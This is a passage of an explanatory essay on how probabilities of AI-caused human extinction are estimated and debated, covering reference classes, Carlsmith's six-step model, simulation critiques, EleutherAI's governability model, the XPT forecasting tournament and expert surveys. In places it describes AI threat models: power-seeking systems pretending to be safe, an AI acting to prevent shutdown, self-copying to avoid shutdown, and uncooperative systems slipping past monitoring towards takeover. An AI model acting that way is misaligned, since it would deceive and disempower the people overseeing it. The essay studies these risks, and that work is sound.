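Combining the classes does not produce a usable single figure, though, because the result depends heavily on the type of average. Using the same table of classes, Freitas-Groff's weighted average for the fifty-year risk is 3.75% with an ordinary mean and 0.03% with a geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to very small values. The three figures worked out above have an ordinary mean of 3.1% and a geometric mean of 0.7%. If the lowest mammal rate replaces the highest, the ordinary mean stays at 3.1% and the geometric mean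 drops to 0.2%.

Averaging improves an estimate when the errors are independent and scattered around the same true value, as when several people guess the weight of an ox. Estimates based on natural extinctions and hominin displacement measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel. Tetlock's three classes for Greece came closer to providing rival estimates of one event. The combined estimates make it harder to treat the risk as obviously negligible, or extinction as obviously the most likely outcome, but they are far too imprecise for a government to determine whether it faces a risk of 0.03% or 4%.

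### Whether a missing class favours a low number

Treating something as very unlikely because it has no precedent is also an argument from a reference class, the class of things that have never happened. That class includes alien landings, but until 1945 it also included the destruction of a city by a single bomb. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly point out that nuclear weapons and climate change would have seemed very implausible as threats to human existence a century ago.

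The Metaculus product manager's reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, compares AI with nuclear escalation. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. The nuclear policy expert James Acton likened forecasting their next use to predicting the 2024 US election from only the few elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. But he thought the attempt worthwhile, partly because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they object only to using such estimates in policy.

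Knowing little about a risk is also no reason to give it a high probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. titotal also shows that even a large dataset can be of little help. A study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular pattern in the numbers of deaths, and extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of extinction by terrorism of about three in a billion over fifty years. But the extension spans more than twice as many powers of ten as the data, and a very slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

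The lack of a reference class does not by itself justify a sceptic's estimate of 0.01% or a worried person's estimate of 10%. Either estimate would need other evidence, such as a model of how the catastrophe would happen.

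## Estimates drawn from a model

A good enough model can yield a probability for something that has never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Before a stakeout, Holmes says his chance of catching the suspect is exactly two thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. The only thing Holmes cannot predict is which bust holds the jewel, so he calculates the probability by counting busts.

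Real models are never this neat, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept one for an existential risk, the impact of a large asteroid.

### The asteroid calculation

Astronomers start from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend that relation to energies nobody has witnessed. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk of such a global catastrophe is the frequency of impacts above that threshold.

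Some invented numbers show how the extension works. Suppose that impacts of a certain small size happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic then happens once in 5⁶, or about 15,600, years. If each tenfold increase makes them six times rarer instead, the answer is about 46,700 years. A small error in this factor matters more the further the estimate is extended, but here it only triples the answer. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of roughly one in a billion per year for large impacts.

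Narayanan and Kapoor say asteroid risk can be modeled this way only because the system is purely physical. Large asteroids follow the same laws of motion as small ones, and publishing a forecast doesn't change an asteroid's course. With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

As titotal points out, there is no reliable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect an incoming asteroid. But as a reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained, astronomers can leave out human action and calculate the danger if nobody does anything, which is what a government needs to know when it decides whether to prepare. AI has no such baseline, because there is no AI without human action, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

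The same reader thought climate change falls in between. People cause it, yet it is fairly clear what "no mitigation" would mean. So a model doesn't have to be purely physical to be useful, as long as it can be used to estimate the risk if people act in a given way. For AI, even that conditional estimate requires a theory of how very capable systems behave.

### Extending a trend in small harms

titotal's estimate of the risk of extinction by terrorism copies the asteroid method without the physics. It extends the trend in past attacks by seven powers of ten, and the slope was not even stable within the records: the exponent that describes it varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. From the same starting point, the difference between those two exponents changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion after seven powers of ten.

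Nobody could do even this much for AI, because there have been far fewer deaths from AI than from terrorism, too few to establish a trend. titotal expects that any trend would imply a very low probability of extinction. That estimate would not be reassuring, because it would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard launched in September 2026, covers several levels of harm, but it uses forecasts by AI models rather than counts of past events.

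### Carlsmith's six steps

Without a trend to extend, a modeller can try to build the estimate from its parts. Some early efforts estimated only one part, the computing power that an AI as capable as a person would need. They assumed that it would need about as many calculations as a human brain, and then had to assume how many a brain performs. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. Counting one calculation per firing at each synapse gives at most a few times 10¹⁷ calculations per second, but a firing might be equivalent to much more or much less than one calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimate, and they note that none of this work addresses loss of control.

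In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), who was working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy at the time, divided the whole path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. His report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would gain them. The table shows his figures, their running product, and two variations that change every step's probability by ten percentage points.

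| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure | Running product | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% | 50% |
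| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product of all six** | **5.1%** | | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

A ten-point change is modest for estimates like these, and few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% as the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build. Yet the highest product is nearly eight times the lowest.

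Carlsmith explained his reasoning at each step. He gave the third step only 40% because selecting strongly against bad behaviour in training might remove most of it, and because a system has to meet several conditions before it would pretend to be safe. At the fourth, he expected smaller failures to give people some warning. At the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. The first figure came from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research and by expert opinion, and he did not derive it in the report.

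He also acknowledged that the total moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about, and that it reached about 40% when he entered high-end figures for every step. He worried that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, who had come to the field because they were concerned about it. He published numbers anyway because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would tell readers less.

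In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Raising the probability of every step by eight percentage points would be enough. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps certain would get 9.9% without changing his other four numbers. But the same progress has also produced evidence about the later steps, so there is little reason to keep those four numbers fixed. The report is now best read as an outline of the argument, with probabilities that date from 2021.

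### Whether multiplying steps biases the answer

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. Silver probably erred by treating the stages as nearly independent, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strength that helps in the later ones.

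Carlsmith knew of this danger. He notes that people find it hard to really imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and that they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list produces a lower product. He also says that the product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he studied, since that catastrophe could happen without all six steps being true. To guard against the effect of the list's length, he tried a three-step version, which also gave about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

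*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The framing can greatly change the estimate. If catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 41%, but if safety requires four things to go right with those same probabilities, the probability of catastrophe is 59%. The two framings would agree if people's probabilities were perfectly consistent, but a forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will get a low risk from the first and a high risk from the second.

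None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5% was too low. Some events can happen only if many other things happen first, and a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly may forget some of them.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, applied a different correction and got a much lower number. It used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed somebody would invent artificial general intelligence and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

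The essay then replaced the averages for each step with random sampling. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The technique came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. The headline figure, a geometric mean, was 1.6%.

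The results cluster at the low end because one low answer can make the whole product small, and even an answer of 100% can't raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

Critics accepted this but disputed the choice of average. In a simpler case with two steps, each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and their ordinary mean is 25%. The essay's method, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result to a probability, gives 12.5%. But if somebody set up this gamble a thousand times, the event would happen about 250 times, so someone betting on it should use 25%.

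Multiplying the average for each step, 50% × 50%, gives the same result. As long as the steps are independent, putting ranges on them does not change the ordinary mean. Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using a different kind of average. One critic put the ordinary mean of the essay's simulations at 9.65%, which is lower than independent draws should give but still six times the headline figure.

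The geometric method is a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, and these answers did come from a survey. The simulations, however, randomly combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system. Someone pessimistic about the first is probably pessimistic about the second, and random mixing removes that correlation. When the respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

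For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, the ordinary mean is the better choice because it counts the harm in the high-risk cases in full. The author cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and recommended more research into whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. That advice holds whichever average is right. The author also wrote that the results depend on catastrophe requiring every step in a chain to occur, and that a 1.6% chance of something this bad would still be worth taking seriously.

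### How one forecaster went from 2.76% to 17.42%

A forecaster can also change the answer a great deal after multiplying the steps. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, began with eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, who runs debates about AI doom, on the theory that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. Robins estimated how likely the claims were and got a 30.63% chance of doom, compared with the 2.76% in the title. Some inputs were hunches, and Robins admitted that one, an 80% chance of a good future once people have solved alignment, was "based on nothing but vibes".

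Robins then multiplied the result by three factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters gave low estimates
- 0.6, because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed

This gave 2.76% by 2040. A commenter noticed that the three factors multiply to 0.09, so the final figure could not have exceeded 9%, even if the eleven claims had made doom certain. Robins called the three factors Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds gives 3.8% from the same inputs.

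Fourteen months later came Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. This post gives the earlier figures as 37.5% before the adjustments and 3.38% after them. Over the year, the estimate from the eleven claims had risen by less than five points, to 42.22%. Robins was more pessimistic about some claims but more hopeful that people would notice and stop a dangerous system, because there had been serious incidents short of catastrophe and people had paid attention to them. The adjustments changed much more. Robins dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with a weighted average, in which superforecasters' estimate of 0.88% counted for 60%:

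0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The old factors would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%. With the new method, a weight of 80% on the superforecasters gives 9.1% and a weight of 50% gives 21.6%. Robins says that most of the increase came from the new method and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. The superforecasters' figure is also for a different outcome, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, though it contributes only about half a percentage point to the total.

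All this is unusually open, and anyone can redo the calculations. But a reader who saw only the two titles would conclude that the evidence had made doom six times as likely in little more than a year, and the two decimal places add to that misleading impression.

### Newer models

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, is a more ambitious attempt. It models how a system changes over time instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind tends to reproduce itself, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, and monitoring catches and corrects some of these.

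With EleutherAI's central settings, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Either halving the rate of accidents or making uncooperative systems about 30% worse at reproducing themselves brings the share just below 10%. More accidents than assumed push the outcome towards takeover. EleutherAI therefore considers both success and failure plausible and does not give a probability of extinction.

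The model's advantage over Carlsmith's approach is that researchers could measure some of its inputs and test some of its predictions. It predicts that newer audits of the same AI system will find more misbehaviour, and EleutherAI found support for this in the documents that Anthropic publishes with its AI models. This test is weak, because better audits would find more misbehaviour under almost any theory. A bigger problem is that for every simulated path that ends well, another with almost the same observed misbehaviour ends badly, so even careful monitoring might not show which path the world is on.

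Other modellers have mostly declined to give a figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components, but it describes its inputs as rough guesses, loosely tied to experts' stated p(doom)s, and makes no predictions. This is sensible, because a model fitted to people's hunches cannot be evidence for those hunches.

Other researchers are adapting methods from nuclear power stations, where engineers know how the parts connect. These methods trace how one failure leads to another and put a probability on each branch. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* describes this work on AI as still in its infancy. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)*, researchers often dispute both the structure of the catastrophic scenarios and the numbers to put in them.

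*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* sets out the structure but gives no probability estimate. It separates existential outcomes that follow an AI-related catastrophe from those that happen without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, so his 5% estimate would exclude a loss of power that never caused visible damage on that scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has a trustworthy model of the whole process is still correct more than two years later.

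### When the model itself may be wrong

Every probability from a model comes with an unstated condition, that the model is right. Ord and colleagues make the condition explicit. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the model's estimate of the risk times the chance that the model is right, plus the risk if the model is wrong times the chance that it is wrong.

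Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the probability would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues say this correction matters much less when the model's estimate is already substantial, and might turn 10% into 10.001%.

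That reassurance holds only if the model is very probably right, and no model of AI catastrophe is. The table applies the formula to a model that gives a 5% risk, using two guesses for the risk if the model is wrong.

| Chance that the model is right | Total if the risk is otherwise 0.1% | Total if the risk is otherwise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 17% |

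In the bottom row, the total depends mostly on the figure the forecaster chose for the case in which the model fails, and only a little on the model's 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this kind of reasoning that a forecaster who allows for model error must guess, because a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws. But this is true of every model, including the asteroid model that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is also a physical system, the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

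Ord and colleagues look at how often scientific work goes wrong, so that the chance of error need not be a pure guess. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These rates are only a rough guide to any particular model, but they show that even a neat calculation can't be treated as infallible. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because both arguments are less likely to be wrong than one alone.

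The claim that every full estimate contains a guess is correct, but it applies to other risks as well as AI. The guess can affect some estimates much more than others. If an asteroid model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, even the worst assumption about that case adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If an AI model is as likely to be wrong as right, the worst assumption can add up to 50 points.

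The formula undermines confident scepticism just as much. A sceptic may have an argument that puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million. If they allow a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of extinction in that case, the total is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the original estimate.

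## Estimates drawn from judgement, and how far they differ

Most people who state a p(doom) arrived at it by reading and arguing about AI for a long time, without using a reference class or a model. Their number is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly they believe the outcome will happen.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction estimates based on judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's intuition can only draw on past cases or on ideas about how events unfold, so it adds no further kind of evidence. If neither source supports a number for AI, an intuition that mixes the two doesn't support one either. They grant that people often can't put good intuitive reasoning into words, but a doubter can then check only the forecaster's record.

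### Why Bayesians think everyone has a number

Bayesians treat all probabilities as degrees of belief, which people should revise by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. They judge what someone believes first by what that person does. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow is acting as if rain has a 30% chance, even if they say the weather is unknowable.

Governments face the same kind of choice about AI. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A government that compares the cost with the expected benefit should pay if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. If it makes that comparison and declines, it has acted as if the probability were lower, even if it never publishes an estimate.

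Bayesians also hold that a person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another. Someone who pays 60 cents for the ticket on rain and another 60 cents for a ticket on no rain has spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whether or not it rains. A person can avoid sure losses like this only if their degrees of belief obey the ordinary rules of probability. Under those rules, nobody can coherently give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100.

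An example from Molly Hickman's *a case for nuanced risk assessment* shows how useful this check is, though she didn't intend it to. Hickman, who had earlier worked on the XPT, is the Metaculus product manager who replied to the essay in 2024. She imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given the attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

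Only the second person's numbers are consistent. In the first person's case, a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times their starting estimate. They should have started higher or raised their estimate to no more than one in 10,000 after the event. If they had only said "very unlikely" and then "more worried", nobody could have caught the mistake.

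But coherence only rules out certain combinations of probabilities. One person can coherently put the risk at one in a million, and another can put it at 90%. Betting is also a poor test of sincerity here, since nobody could collect on extinction. The Bayesian reply shows that people who make decisions about AI act as if they had some estimate, and that stating it exposes errors, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt that estimate.

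### Alexander, Shapira and Hickman on unique events

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, defends such numbers by comparing them with ordinary language. People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050, and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but these are different degrees of unlikeliness. Expressing such differences in words takes more and more phrases, which everybody has to understand in the same way. Alexander thinks percentages express them better. Hickman makes a similar point with an old study in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely different probabilities to phrases of this kind.

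Alexander's best argument relies on the record of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events to which they assign 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. So there is a reason to prefer 17% to 38%, even though this impeachment can happen only once. Alexander says that anyone who still objects to the word "probability" can call it "shmrobability" instead. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

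Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they value track records in geopolitics. But 17% is better than 38% because Samotsvety's earlier forecasts matched events, and nobody has a record like that for extinctions. Alexander's 20% takes the same form as the impeachment forecast, but without the track record that made that forecast worth using.

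Alexander anticipates part of this. He writes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but that a probability is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The 50% is dubious because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are extinction, survival under permanent machine rule, and neither, the same ignorance gives extinction a probability of one third. But Alexander is right that nobody starts from complete ignorance.

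He also answers the complaint that a number is no substitute for an argument. He compares saying that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, the listener learns that knowledgeable people have reasons for their view, and where to look for them. That seems fair, but the listener still has to examine those reasons, and climatologists can support theirs with measurements and tested models.

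Liron Shapira criticised the argument more harshly in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), published within days of the essay. He went through an interview with Kapoor point by point and called the argument "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". If he meant that Kapoor and Narayanan refused to give one-off events a probability, they didn't. A good Bayesian can accept Shapira's p(doom) as a legitimate degree of belief and still give it no weight.

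Shapira's defence applies better to his disagreement with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who debated him in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*. They side with the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them, and that making a theory more probable is the wrong aim. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* is a podcast reply to all five of Alexander's arguments. The case against using p(doom) in policy doesn't require a view as radical as Masrani and Chugg's.

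Hickman gives the most practical defence. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could use the changing forecast to combine contradictory reports, and Hickman thinks forecasts of AI risk can be used in the same way. She is therefore untroubled that a repeat of the XPT might give different results.

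The comparison with Ukraine helps Hickman only up to a point, because events settled that question in eleven weeks. If p(doom) rises from 5% to 10%, the danger may have grown or forecasters may have become more nervous, and no comparable event will show which. Her argument is stronger when she asks Narayanan and Kapoor for numbers in turn. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She also asks what range of risk levels they have in mind when they call for policies that suit a range. Both questions are hard to answer without the kind of number they distrust.

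### Ranges of probability

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't necessarily reflect how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who has no idea which way it is biased.

A 50% estimate is enough for a bet on a single toss, whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is completely unknown. But if each coin lands heads once, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, while Laplace's rule puts the chance for the other coin at two thirds. The two 50% estimates respond differently to evidence, which matters to a government that could gather some before it acts.

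Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent a belief as a range of probabilities. Someone might judge that the evidence supports any probability from 0.1% to 10% for an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. A remedy that is certain to work and costs $500 million is then worth buying, because its break-even probability is 0.05%, below the whole range. A $200 billion remedy breaks even at 20%, above the whole range, so it is too expensive. A $20 billion remedy breaks even at 2%, inside the range, so the evidence doesn't establish whether it is worth buying. Bayesians reply that the government must still either buy it or not, and will act as if the probability were above or below 2%. That is true, but the range at least shows which decision depends on a guess.

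Narayanan and Kapoor are sympathetic to giving estimates as ranges. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they note that the usual theory of scoring forecasts assumes a belief is a single value, when it tends to be a wide range. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should then report the mean of that range, which can be a strange summary of what they believe. For example, someone might think it 90% likely that the right figure is 0.1% and 10% likely that it is 30%. The mean is about 3.1% and the median is 0.1%, so this person would report about 3% without believing that the risk is anywhere near that figure.

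### The tournament

The best evidence on how far informed people differ comes from the XPT, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the XPT had 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours each on it.

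Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their numbers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for further debate and revision. A final stage followed before forecasts closed on 31 October.

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more for accurate predictions. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers wanted to find out whether these measures give an early sign of who is reliable over the long run.

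Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
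| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The much-quoted 3% is the median answer of 29 people. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower and a quarter put it at 12% or higher, a 48-fold difference, compared with an eightfold difference between the two groups' medians. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1% and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph.

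The written arguments explain some of this. Sceptics noted that millions of people live in remote places and argued that an AI would gain little for the effort of killing them all. Others worried that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, or that it would need to succeed only once. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they deny that it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

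The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, so they presumably considered AI the more neglected danger. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, they put nuclear weapons first in their final answers.

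### Why debate changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of paid argument. It calls this puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence.

People who start far apart can disagree for a long time under Bayes' rule, even if they accept the same evidence. Suppose both groups accepted a piece of evidence that tripled the odds of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.38% to 1.1% and the experts' from 3% to 8.5%, so the experts' estimate would still be more than seven times as high. But neither group's estimate moved much, so people mostly didn't regard the other side's arguments as strong new evidence.

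Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for confirmation of their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Those who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group was five people, and Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may have predicted others' answers well because they know each other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the short-run questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

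The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. The funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the changes had nothing to do with the discussions.

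The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found little support for the idea that the two groups hadn't listened to each other. The sceptics had put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

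The groups differed more on the pace of later events. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking would exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Those figures cover much more than extinction, so they don't mean the sceptics expect extinction eventually.

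There was already some evidence of this in a survey taken after the XPT. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, while AI experts put it at 2%, about nine times as high. On the assumption that human-level AI arrived by 2070, the estimates were 1% and 6%. With the same assumption and a deadline of 2200, they were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was little more than twice the superforecasters'.

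The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post suggested that concerned participants need such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The second reader has the stronger argument, but that claim could justify an estimate of 2% as easily as one of 0.12%.

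### Surveys of larger groups

Surveys have more respondents than the XPT but take far less time than its dozens of hours. For the best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions about extinction. The most quoted was how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

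Another version asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The surveyed researchers also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

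According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported the survey result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, omitting that the figure also covered disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor object that survey respondents may not be typical, and that averaging forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share a bias.

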